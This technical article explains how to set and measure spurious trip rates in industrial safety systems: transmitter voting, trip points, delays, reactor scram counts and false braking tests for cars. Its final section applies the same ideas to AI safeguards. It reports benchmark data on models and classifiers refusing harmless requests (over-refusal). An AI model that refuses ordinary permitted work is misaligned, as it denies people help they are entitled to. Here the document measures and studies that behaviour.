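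The 2oo2 figure leaves out common causes. Including them would lower it slightly, to 0.0083, because two transmitters that fail together disable the function once instead of twice. The functional safety company exida explains the same effect for four valves voting 4oo4, where a higher beta improved the PFD.

Common causes limit the gain from 2oo3. They account for about 87 percent of its PFD and nearly all of its spurious trips. Adding a fourth transmitter with 2oo4 voting would lower the PFD only from 0.00050 to 0.00044, because in the ordinary beta model a common cause disables all four.

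The PDS method gives a higher PFD for 2oo3. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists the method's correction factors as 1.0 for 1oo2, 2.0 for 2oo3 and 1.1 for 2oo4. With these factors, 2oo3 has about twice the PFD of 1oo2 and a tenth of its spurious trips. That is still a good tradeoff for most plants, but a fourth transmitter now looks more useful because it would halve the PFD, to 0.00048, while raising the transmitters' spurious trip rate by 40 percent.

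Beta may be higher than designers assume. Hauge and colleagues suggest 15 percent for process transmitters, which raises the 2oo3 PFD to 0.0007. They warn that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. Their results varied widely between sites, and some sites had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so a plant's own records are a better guide than the average.

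The low spurious trip rate of 2oo3 also depends on detecting the first false reading. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems*, the usual formulas assume that something reveals it, such as an alarm when the transmitters disagree. Without that alarm, a transmitter stuck high could keep voting to trip until the next annual test, and the group's spurious trip rate would rise by about 40 percent.

Two extra transmitters may be cheap compared with lost production. Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021), in *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements*, consider a plant producing 5,000 barrels of oil a day, where a single level transmitter causes a false three-hour shutdown once in ten years. They count the oil as delayed, not lost, and value the delay at 25 percent of its price, or $938 a year. A 2oo3 arrangement costs $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, so it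 just pays for itself. But they leave out maintenance, which would cancel the benefit if it cost $138 a year. The case for 2oo3 is much stronger at a larger plant, or one that takes a day to restart.

Better transmitter voting does little to reduce the pipeline's calculated spurious trips, because the valves cause 83 percent of them. At the rate of 2.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours that Ottermo and colleagues report for shutdown valves, the 1oo2 pair has a PFD of 0.0011. If the logic solver adds 0.0004, the function's PFD is 0.0020, well inside the SIL 2 band. Removing one valve would cut spurious trips from 0.063 to 0.037 a year but raise the PFD to 0.011, just outside the band. Testing the remaining valve every six months would bring the PFD down to 0.006 without raising the calculated spurious trip rate, but each full test would close the only valve and stop the flow.

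### The trip point as a threshold

Even with perfect transmitters, the safety system will stop the pipeline if normal pressure swings exceed the trip point. Suppose the pressure is normally distributed with a mean of 38 bar and a standard deviation of 2 bar, and the logic solver takes one independent reading an hour. With a trip point of 44 bar, three standard deviations above the mean, about one reading in 740 exceeds the limit, which gives about 12 false demands a year. Raising the trip point to 46 bar reduces this to about 0.3 a year.

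Voting doesn't prevent these trips, because all three transmitters measure the same pressure swing. If the scatter came instead from independent noise of the same size in each transmitter, 2oo3 voting at 44 bar would cut the 12 trips a year to about 0.05. An engineer should therefore find out whether the pressure or the measurement is varying before buying more transmitters.

Raising the trip point leaves less time to stop a real overpressure. If the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a second, a trip at 44 bar leaves 20 seconds before the pipe reaches its 48-bar limit, and a trip at 46 bar leaves 10. Some of that margin has to cover measurement error. If the pipeline's transmitters could read 0.5 bar low, a trip set at 46 bar might not happen until 46.5. ISA's (2018) standard on set points for nuclear plants cites a federal rule that protection must correct the most severe expected upset before the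 process exceeds its safety limit, and notes that instrument drift has led to numerous incident reports. In *Embracing the Safety Lifecycle* (Montague, 2014), an Emerson engineer warns that a badly chosen trip point can negate a safety function.

The same problem arises wherever a yes-or-no decision depends on an uncertain measurement. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with eye pressure, which is usually higher in people with glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but also flags more healthy eyes. In their breast cancer example, relaxing the threshold detects 95 of 100 cancers instead of 80, but raises false positives from 20 to 50 per 100 healthy women.

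The best threshold depends on how common the condition is and how much harm each error does. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives the rule. The best threshold is the reading *t* at which

*f*₁(*t*) × *p* × cost of a miss = *f*₀(*t*) × (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive

Here *p* is the share of cases that have the condition, and *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the probability densities of the reading with and without it. At this threshold, a small move in either direction increases the expected harm from one type of error by as much as it reduces the expected harm from the other. Suppose a missed disease shortens life by half a year and a false positive shortens it by a twentieth of a year. If 10 percent of people have the disease, the best threshold in the Academies' example detects 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 17 percent of healthy people. If only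 1 percent have it, the best threshold is much stricter, detecting 42 percent of cases and wrongly flagging 1 percent of healthy people.

The best trip point is therefore higher when real demands are rare and lower when accidents are severe. Unlike a screening test, though, a pressure trip with a high setting still detects a real overpressure, because the pressure passes through every possible trip point as it rises, but the trip may act too late. The next table applies the rule to the pipeline. It assumes that the function takes 10 seconds to stop the flow, a false trip costs $400,000, as before, an overpressure that gets through costs $400 million, and real demands come once in ten years. The shares of fast-rising overpressures are invented.

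| Trip point | False demands a year | Fastest rise the function can stop | Share of overpressures that rise faster | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 bar | 12 | 0.4 bar/s | 0.1% | $4.8 million |
| 45 bar | 2.0 | 0.3 bar/s | 0.3% | $0.9 million |
| 46 bar | 0.28 | 0.2 bar/s | 1% | $0.5 million |
| 47 bar | 0.03 | 0.1 bar/s | 5% | $2.0 million |

The cheapest of these settings, 46 bar, is unacceptable because one overpressure in 100 would get through even with every component working. That uses up the whole SIL 2 allowance of 0.01 before counting hardware failures. The cost rule lets savings from fewer false trips offset the cost of extra accidents, whereas a safety specification limits accidents before considering cost. The owner has to choose 45 bar or lower and accept at least two false trips a year, unless something other than the trip point changes.

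Steadier pressure control would be such a change. If it reduced the standard deviation from 2 bar to 1.5, a trip at 45 bar would produce 0.013 false demands a year instead of 2.0 and would stop real overpressures just as early. The expected cost would fall to about $0.13 million a year. Swets and colleagues distinguish moving the threshold, which changes the balance of errors at a fixed accuracy, from improving the evidence, which reduces the overlap between the two distributions. A designer can use the smaller overlap to reduce false trips, late trips or both.

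The calculated trip rates are rough because the example assumes that pressure follows a normal distribution even four standard deviations from its average, where few real processes do. The example also assumes one independent reading per hour, and one per minute would produce 60 times as many false demands. An operating plant can avoid both assumptions by counting how often its recorded pressure has risen above each candidate trip point.

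### Delays and filters

Some false readings last only a moment, such as a spike of electrical noise. A delay timer ignores them by requiring several readings in a row beyond the limit. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculated the effect for an alarm whose normal and faulty readings overlap heavily. For each timer, they chose the threshold that made the false and missed alarm rates equal:

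| Readings required in a row | False alarm rate, equal to missed alarm rate | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 |

Adnan and colleagues wanted at most 4 percent false alarms, 3 percent missed alarms and an average delay of six readings. Only the timer that requires four readings meets all three limits.

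The drop in missed alarms would not carry over to a trip. It happens partly because the alarm also needs several normal readings in a row to clear, so a brief dip during a fault does not silence it. A trip stays in force until an operator resets it, so this requirement makes no difference. For the same reason, a deadband, which clears an alarm at a lower reading than the one that raised it, does not prevent a first false trip.

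The calculation also assumes that each reading is independent of the last, but a five-minute pressure swing produces hundreds of high readings in a row and would cause a trip despite a two-second timer. Filters that average recent readings remove fast noise, but to remove a slow swing they must average over at least its full length, and a real overpressure could burst the pipe in that time. Even a two-second delay on the pipeline would reduce the fastest pressure rise that a 45-bar trip could stop, from 0.3 to 0.25 bar a second.

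### Two trip points instead of one

A long delay is safe if a second, higher trip point acts immediately. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, describes a design for steam stations at a British refinery. Each station reduces the pressure of hot steam and cools it to 230 °C with sprays from two water supplies. The older pipework downstream is rated for only 280 °C, so the station's inlet valve has to close if the steam gets too hot. Losing one water supply raises the temperature, but the other can bring it back down if the control system opens its valve further. A trip would then be unnecessary, and Gould says the station could take several shifts to recover from it.

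The design starts a five-minute timer at 280 °C and trips only if the steam is still too hot when the timer runs out. At 400 °C it trips at once. Gould simulated the loss of one water supply and assumed that the control system took no corrective action. The steam passed 280 °C after 44 seconds and levelled off at 393 °C, but the pipe wall warmed more slowly and took 6 minutes 56 seconds to reach its limit. The five-minute delay leaves 1 minute 12 seconds for the trip to work, and the estimated response time is 15 to 60 seconds. When Gould simulated the loss of both supplies, the steam reached 400 °C after 3 minutes 47 seconds, which left 1 minute 19 seconds for the trip to work.

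These margins are narrow. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a common rule of thumb that a function should respond in less than half the time between its trip point and the accident. For the delayed trip, that limit would be 36 seconds, which the upper estimate of 60 exceeds. Dearden considers the rule arbitrary and suggests allowing for the equipment slowing down in service, with a default of 2 percent a year for valves and sensors in clean fluids. Compounded over ten years, 60 seconds becomes about 73, one second more than the 72 available. Shortening the delay by half a minute would restore a comfortable margin and still give the control system four and a half minutes. Gould leaves the detailed response time to an instrument engineer and says the delay can be shortened if necessary.

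Other staged designs begin with a milder action. Ansari and colleagues describe a plant with four levels of shutdown, which stop one piece of equipment, one production train, the whole plant, or the whole plant with its pressure released. They estimate that restarting the whole plant takes three hours if it stays pressurised and five if it does not. A false signal that stops only one pump costs much less than either kind of whole-plant shutdown, so by the threshold rule the designer can let the pump trip on weaker evidence.

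On the pipeline, the control system could throttle the flow at 44 bar, with the valves closing only at a higher pressure. Each of the 12 false demands a year would then reduce throughput slightly. However, the designer could not count on the throttling when calculating the PFD, because failures of the same control system cause most real demands. The specification would also need to state whether its ceiling covers throttling as well as full closures.

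### What to do about a detected fault

When the diagnostics find a faulty transmitter, the program can respond in several ways. In the table below, each of the pipeline's three transmitters has two detected faults per million hours, and repairs take 72 hours.

| Response | Added spurious trips a year | Added PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valves at once | 0.05 | None |
| Count the fault as a vote to trip | 0.002 | None |
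| Ignore the transmitter and require the other two to agree | None | 0.00002 |
| Bypass the whole function during the repair | None | 0.0004 |

Closing the valves at once would bring the function's total to about 0.11 spurious trips a year, above its ceiling of 0.1. Each of the next two options barely reduces safety or production. Bypassing the function nearly doubles the PFD of the transmitter group and has no advantage over ignoring the faulty transmitter.

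Long repairs make the choice more important. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a 1oo2 pair with the same dangerous failure rate as the transmitters above and a repair time of one month, as might happen under the sea. Disabling both channels during repairs adds 0.0015 to the PFD, 57 times the contribution of hidden independent failures. Isolating only the failed channel adds far less, about 0.000007. Their table lists 0.000037 because it leaves out the probability that there is a failure to repair, a factor that appears in their derivation. Stopping the plant during the repair adds nothing to the PFD but loses a month of production.

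### Loss of power

A designer must also decide what happens when the power fails. Gamma Electronics' *Measurement and Control* recommends that loss of power should cause a trip wherever possible (de-energise-to-trip), and applies the same principle to sensors. A transmitter for a high-pressure trip can send a low signal when the pressure is high, so that a broken wire, which also gives a low signal, causes a trip. If the power supply fails once in 20 years, de-energise-to-trip adds 0.05 spurious trips a year, half the pipeline's allowance. A second supply with a battery can prevent most of those trips without changing the direction the valve fails.

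Where a false trip would be dangerous, as with the hydrocracker's depressuring valve, the designer can choose energise-to-trip, but the function then cannot act during a power failure. Power failures tend to upset the process, so a demand may come during one. A hidden break in the wiring is worse, because it can last until the next test. At one break per two million hours and a yearly test, it adds 0.0022 to the PFD, more than all the pipeline's other equipment together. The designer can monitor the circuit continuously so that a break raises an alarm.

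### Better components

Replacing the pipeline's valves with ones that close by themselves half as often would cut its spurious trips from 0.063 to 0.037 a year. This matches the reduction from removing one valve, without increasing the PFD.

The designer has to check both failure rates when comparing products, because more false trips can raise a device's safe failure fraction. In its study of a motor's safety stop, *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) leaves out safe failures, such as a temperature sensor stopping a cool motor, so the fraction can improve only through better detection of dangerous faults.

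Reducing common causes of failure helps a 2oo3 group more than adding another transmitter. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of pressure sensors that share one connection to the pipe, which solids can plug. Separate connections remove that cause, and different makes of transmitter are less likely to share a design fault. But mixing makes adds complexity and gives technicians more chances to make mistakes, so some industries avoid it. Rausand and Lundteigen also criticise the IEC 61508 checklist used to estimate beta, because fixing one or two weaknesses may not change the result. A designer should still make a useful separation even if the calculated beta stays the same.

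### When the two requirements conflict

The pipeline cannot meet both requirements by adjusting the trip point alone. Equipment failures already cause 0.063 spurious trips a year, which leaves 0.037 for pressure swings. Staying within that limit requires a trip point of about 46.9 bar, but any trip point of 46 bar or higher fails SIL 2. The next table adds equipment failures to those caused by pressure swings and late trips.

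| Design | Trip point | Spurious trips a year | PFD | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 bar | 2.1 | 0.005 | No |
| Original | 46 bar | 0.34 | 0.012 | No |
| Original | 47 bar | 0.09 | 0.05 | No |
| Standard deviation cut to 1.5 bar | 45 bar | 0.08 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Average pressure cut to 36 bar | 45 bar | 0.09 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Flow stopped in 3 seconds instead of 10 | 47 bar | 0.09 | Under 0.005 | Yes |

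Each solution has a drawback. Lowering the pressure reduces throughput, and closing a valve in three seconds can cause a damaging surge in a liquid pipeline. Steadier control looks best here, and only it leaves room for the 0.02 trips a year that technicians might cause by applying test pressure to two transmitters, but it may be impossible if the swings come from a customer's demand for gas.

If no such change is practical, safety comes first. Ye calls safety the function's primary objective and a low spurious trip rate an additional one. Adnan and colleagues advise relaxing the requirements when no timer setting can meet them all, but the owner of a trip can relax the ceiling only if it was set for financial reasons. On the pipeline, that would mean accepting about two false trips a year, at a cost of more than $800,000. If the ceiling is based on restart risk, the owner has to change the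 process. The owner could run the line at a lower pressure, or replace the weaker pipe with one rated for 139 bar, which would remove the need for this trip.

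## Testing the limit before use and counting trips in service

A design calculated to meet its spurious trip limit may still exceed it in service, so the plant has to keep checking. Counting trips is not enough, because some are responses to real demands and must be excluded, and a function that should trip falsely once in ten years produces too few events to estimate its true rate.

### Sorting real demands from false ones

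After each trip, someone has to decide whether the function met a real demand, responded to a false one or failed by itself. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, describe where the evidence comes from on oil and gas installations. Sensors, logic and valves leave events in a message log, and an information system turns these into an automatic shutdown report. The report normally shows only whether each component acted, so a person must go through it and investigate. On the pipeline, the evidence might point to these causes:

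| Evidence after the trip | Class | Counts towards the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure reached the trip point because the control loop failed | Real demand | No |
| The pressure reached the trip point in a normal swing | False demand | Yes |
| A technician was applying test pressure to two transmitters | False demand | Yes |
| Two transmitters read high while a separate gauge read normal | Equipment failure | Yes |
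| A valve closed before the logic solver sent a command | Equipment failure | Yes |

Trips caused by normal pressure swings are the hardest to classify as spurious or genuine, because the trip stops the flow before anyone can see whether the pressure would have fallen by itself. The best evidence is usually whether technicians find a fault that could have raised the pressure further.

Suppose the function trips four times in five years: twice because the control loop failed, once because a valve closed by itself, and once because a technician made a mistake. That is 0.4 real demands and 0.4 spurious trips a year, each four times the figure in the specification. With a PFD of 0.005, the higher demand rate means the pipeline faces an unprotected overpressure once in 500 years instead of once in 2,000. If the crew logs all four as false trips, the record hides this increase. If the crew logs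 all four as real demands, the function seems to meet its spurious trip limit, and nobody looks for the fault in the valve.

*Mostly Leading Indicators*, an article by the software vendor Hexagon, recommends comparing the real demand rate with the rate the designers assumed, and tracing each demand to a scenario in the hazard study. A demand that matches no scenario reveals a hazard the study missed. When evidence about whether a trip was spurious is missing or contradictory, the cautious approach is to count it as spurious when checking the maximum spurious trip rate and as real when checking the demand rate.

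### How much one record can prove

If spurious trips arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* trips is

P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

where *m* is the expected number, the rate multiplied by the time. A function running exactly at a ceiling of 0.1 a year has an *m* of 0.5 over five years. It has a 61 percent chance of no trips, a 30 percent chance of one, and a 9 percent chance of two or more.

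A function that trips at exactly the ceiling rate of 0.1 a year has a one in eleven chance of tripping at least twice in five years. Two trips in that time give an observed rate of four times the ceiling, but the 90 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.07 to 1.3 a year, which includes the ceiling. Five years without a trip is even weaker evidence, because a function that trips at three times the ceiling rate has a 22 percent chance of such a record. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a trip.

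The chance that the function complies differs from the 9 percent because it also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe beforehand. Hauge and Lundteigen give a method for combining a short record with the predicted failure rate. They developed it for dangerous failures, but the mathematics also works for trips. By default, the method counts the prediction as one failure already observed over the predicted average time between failures. The pipeline's predicted rate of 0.063 a year therefore counts as one trip in 16 years. Adding two trips in five years gives 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14 a year, which is above the ceiling. On the same assumptions, the chance that the true rate exceeds the ceiling rises from about 20 percent before start-up to about 65 percent. That increase justifies an investigation, but it would not prove that the design is at fault.

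### Pooling similar functions

A site with twenty similar functions collects 100 function-years of experience in five years. If all of them run exactly at 0.1 a year, the site should expect ten spurious trips. An engineer who wants no more than a 5 percent risk of a false accusation would act at three trips for a single function, or at sixteen for the whole group:

| True rate of each function | Chance that one function has 3 or more trips | Chance that twenty functions have 16 or more |
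|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year (at the ceiling) | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 a year | 8% | 84% |
| 0.3 a year | 19% | Over 99% |

Pooling trip counts across functions makes a nearly useless test a good one, but it can hide one bad function among many good ones. If nineteen functions each trip 0.05 times a year and the twentieth trips once a year, the group would average 9.75 trips in five years, just under the ceiling of 10. The engineer therefore also has to check each function's count, since five trips in five years from one function would almost never happen by chance at a rate of 0.1 a year.

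Hauge and Lundteigen pool data by component instead of by function. They multiply the number of similar components by the observation time and the assumed failure rate to get a target. If a site has 40 shutdown valves and expects each to close by itself three times per million hours, it should see about five such closures in five years. Comparing the actual count with this target tests the assumption that mattered most in the pipeline's calculation. The method works only if the valves do similar work and technicians record the failure mode each time.

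### Counting reactor scrams

The American nuclear industry has counted shutdowns publicly for more than two decades. A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor, for example by inserting control rods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours in which the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction. That is about a year of operation at 80 percent of capacity. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in effect since January 2025, gives the formula:

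value = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in those quarters

| Value | Band | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | Green | About 95 percent of plants had stayed within it |
| Above 3 | White | Outside the industry's normal range |
| Above 6 | Yellow | Adds about 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of core damage |
| Above 25 | Red | Adds about 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of core damage |

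White can bring closer oversight, yellow brings specific NRC action, and red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. The white limit, which plants are most likely to cross, reflects the industry's past performance, while the yellow and red limits come from risk models. Dividing the added risk by the number of scrams implies roughly two to four core-damage accidents per million scrams. An owner needs this kind of figure to set a maximum spurious trip rate based on restart risk, but most process plants lack one.

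The indicator counts more than spurious trips. The industry's reporting guideline, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), counts scrams from spurious signals, equipment failures, human error and real upsets, whether the protection system or an operator starts them. NEI (2013) excludes planned tests, scrams at low power that complete a normal planned shutdown, and shutdowns ahead of a tornado. A newer revision has governed reporting since January 2025, according to NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, and the indicator still covers all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic.

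Counting everything avoids most arguments about whether a demand was real. A companion indicator, for scrams with complications, requires more judgement. It accounted for four of the eight formal questions about indicator rules since 2022, according to Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026). Riti wrote for NEI, which wants NRC to abolish that indicator and rely on the simpler count. Benney's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026) reports that NRC acknowledged the proposal at a meeting in April. Participants also discussed a plant whose power had settled just short of the 20 percent change that a third indicator counts. The industry argued that a later drift past that threshold should not count.

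The scram indicator is also slow to detect a reactor that scrams too often. NRC shows no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, and at 2,400 hours a single scram gives a value of 2.9, just inside green. A reactor that runs for more than 7,000 hours leaves green only if it has at least four scrams in a year. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 779 scrams in the United States since 2011, or about one per reactor every two years. A reactor with four times that rate would have only a 14 percent chance of four or more scrams in a given year.

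### Whether the count discourages justified scrams

In March 2000, industry representatives told NRC that counting manual scrams might make operators hesitate to scram when they should. A six-month pilot test of a replacement indicator, which counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, began that October. NRC (2002) reports that the pilot plants recorded the same eight scrams under both definitions. But when staff reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. With a simple clarification, the replacement would have counted six of them, but nobody found a simple clarification that would cover the other seven. NRC kept the original indicator, concluding that the replacement was less complete and did not remove the supposed incentive to hesitate.

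That was a reasonable decision about the replacement, but it didn't settle the objection. The pilot compared two ways of counting scrams that happened, so it could not detect scrams that operators delayed or avoided. Operators started 315 of the scrams in NukeWorker's log, about 40 percent, so they do use the manual scram, but the log can't show how many more there would have been without the indicator. A better test would examine upsets in which the procedures called for a manual scram and measure how long operators took to start it.

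Leaving manual scrams out of the count creates a different incentive. Plants report their automatic shutdown-system trips on the Canadian regulator's form, CNSC's *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024). An operator who expects an automatic trip can keep it out of such a count by shutting the reactor down by hand a few seconds earlier. This is the safer of the two incentives because it rewards early action. A plant could also record manual shutdowns separately, without a limit, so that they remain visible but don't count against the operators.

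### Testing cars for false braking

A car's automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. A false activation at speed can cause a rear-end crash, so the system has no harmless safe state. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a standard for these systems that includes tests for false activation before sale but sets no maximum rate.

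eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as in force in August 2026, sets two false-activation scenarios. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate, 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long, like those road crews use to cover trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each scenario with and without the driver braking. In the runs with braking, the driver presses the pedal 1.1 seconds before the plate or the gap, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g.

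The car fails if automatic braking raises peak deceleration by 0.25 g or more above what the driver's braking alone would produce. Automatic braking just under that limit would slow the car by almost 9 km/h every second, and the car would still pass. A false warning sound also doesn't count as a failure.

The standard applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029. Hulshof (2026), writing for a maker of vehicle test equipment, reports in *FMVSS 127* that the standard was under court challenge early this year but the deadline had not moved.

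Drivers on ordinary roads complain of "phantom braking", sudden braking with no visible cause. But the tests take place in daylight on a dry, even track, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. The car never drives towards a low sun or under a bridge or overhead sign, and nothing except the test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of its path. A system that brakes for the shadow of a bridge could therefore pass every run.

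Even for the steel plate, a few test runs are weak evidence. A system that brakes falsely for one plate in ten has an 81 percent chance of passing two runs. Testers might never see a false activation in a car that brakes falsely once in 50,000 km, but a million such cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would produce 300,000 false activations a year.

Complaints cover the conditions that the tests leave out, but they don't give a rate. Many drivers never complain, and nobody knows how far all the cars have driven. Each complaint also has to be classified, as a trip does, because the car may have detected a real hazard that the driver missed, or adaptive cruise control may have applied the brakes. To measure a rate comparable to a plant's, a manufacturer would have to record each activation with its sensor data, classify it, and divide the number of false ones by the distance driven.

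A false-activation limit matters more here because drivers can't bypass the system as plant operators can. The standard forbids manufacturers from providing a control that turns off the required braking, with a few exceptions such as police cars and tow mode.

### What each measure can miss

A predicted rate, a scenario test and a counted rate provide different information, and people under pressure to meet a limit can distort each in a different way.

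| Measure | What it can establish | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate | Whether the design can meet the ceiling if the data are right | Choose optimistic failure rates, or leave out false demands |
| Scenario test | Whether the system behaves correctly in known situations | Tune it to recognise the test objects, or brake just below the limit |
| Counted rate | How often the system acted falsely in real use | Reclassify trips, delay manual shutdowns, or bypass the function |

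Only the predicted trip rate is available while the design is still cheap to change. A scenario test can catch a specific defect before anyone relies on the system, and testers can make the test harder to game by varying the objects and speeds without notice. NHTSA's standard varies the speed in tests of whether a car stops for another car, but fixes it at 80 km/h in tests for false activation.

Of the three, only the count measures the trip rate that the ceiling limits, but it is available only after the function has been in service. Bypassing the function also makes the count look better, because a bypassed function can't trip. A plant should therefore divide its trips by the hours the function was in service, much as the NRC divides by the hours a reactor is critical. Nobody whose bonus depends on meeting the ceiling should decide which trips were false.

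### When the count exceeds the ceiling

Hauge and Lundteigen advise plants to analyse the causes when a group of components fails more often than its target, and to look for ways to reduce future failures. For spurious trips, the remedy depends on the cause. If burnt-out solenoid coils closed the pipeline's valves, the plant can replace the coils with a better type. If technicians caused the trips, changing the test procedure may be enough. If normal pressure swings caused them, the owner has to steady the pressure or reconsider the trip point.

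A new trip point needs the same justification as the original, even though raising it costs almost nothing and reduces spurious trips immediately. On the pipeline, moving it from 45 to 46 bar would take the function out of the SIL 2 band. Hauge and Lundteigen require any change to what the function must do to go back to the appropriate design phase, which may be the hazard analysis. The engineer has to recalculate the response time and the PFD, revise the specification and test the function at its new setting. Lengthening a delay timer requires the same steps, because Hauge and Lundteigen count every software change as a modification of the safety system.

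Trips recorded before a redesign don't show how often the new function will trip, and the owner can't wait 30 years for proof that it complies. The owner can find out sooner by counting events that come close to a trip. Suppose the trip point stays at 45 bar and steadier control is installed that should reduce the standard deviation of the pressure from 2 bar to 1.5 bar. On the earlier assumptions, hourly readings above 44 bar should then fall from about 12 a year to 0.3. A year of pressure records would show whether the change had worked.

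## Measuring false positives in AI safeguards

Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, and the companies that provide them add safeguards so that they won't help with weapons or computer crime. A harmful request corresponds to a real demand on a safety system. Blocking a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, is a false positive, like a valve closing on a healthy pipeline. Engineers call a habit of doing this over-refusal. To measure it, a company has to decide what counts as a block, what to divide the number of blocks by, and which blocks were wrong.

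### What counts as a trip

The model may refuse a request, as its developer trained it to do in some cases, or a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system that screens requests and answers, may block the exchange. Either can stop a request on its own, so their false positives add up, much as those of the pipeline's two valves do. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 ordinary chemistry queries on Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model refused 3.6 percent of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. A company that reported only one of these figures would show about half the total.

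Blocks by a filter and refusals by a model need separate counts because they have different remedies. A developer can adjust a filter's threshold in minutes but has to retrain a model. A filter can also hide refusals the model would have made, because the model never receives the blocked tasks. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave legitimate biology tasks to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's filter blocked 40 percent of the tasks before they reached its GPT-5.5 model, and the model declined another 4 percent, or about 7 percent of the tasks it received. Loosening the filter would send the model more suspicious-looking tasks, so its refusals would probably rise.

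A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which resembles throttling the pipeline rather than closing it. The user gets an answer, though it may be a worse one, so a count of refusals does not include the event. A company that uses fallbacks has to count them separately and measure how much they reduce answer quality. Outsiders can recognise a filter's standard refusal message, but they may not notice a fallback unless the company labels it.

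Evaluators also need to decide whether partial answers count as refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts. On the harmless prompts, the models refused 20 percent of the time and gave hedged or incomplete answers another 18 percent. Counting those answers as refusals would nearly double the false refusal rate.

### Prompts that only look harmful

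Researchers first measured over-refusal with prompts written to provoke it. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. They added 200 harmful questions because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. An unmoderated Mistral model came close to answering everything. It fully refused under 1 percent of the harmless questions, but it also complied with some of the most dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22 percent. Without its original standing instructions, it fully refused only 14 percent.

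Newer models soon answered nearly all the harmless XSTest questions, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write new test prompts. One model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as harmless prompts that still looked suspicious, and three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) still uses XSTest's 250 harmless questions to measure over-refusal.

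Automated labels can mark harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10 percent of the rewritten prompts were really harmful, about 1.8 percent of those that passed the vote would still be harmful. The share could be higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful. A model that answers every prompt in that subset may therefore have answered some it should have refused.

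Like the steel-plate test for automatic braking, these benchmarks cover known hard cases and don't measure the false positive rate in ordinary use. A small benchmark also can't prove that the rate is low. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a program that screens genome-editing plans, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the true false positive rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But all 288 came from three templates, and if only the templates count as independent, the upper limit is 63 percent.

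### Counting on ordinary traffic

Anthropic has published rates from real use for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects that a language model uses to generate training examples. In the first generation, one classifier screened the user's request, and another screened the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

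An early version of the classifiers, built to put resisting attacks above almost everything else, refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues set explicit limits on false positives, tried combinations of thresholds, and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. They could also refuse at most 5 percent of single WildChat questions. These limits are the closest equivalent to a maximum spurious trip rate, although they apply to chosen test data rather than live traffic.

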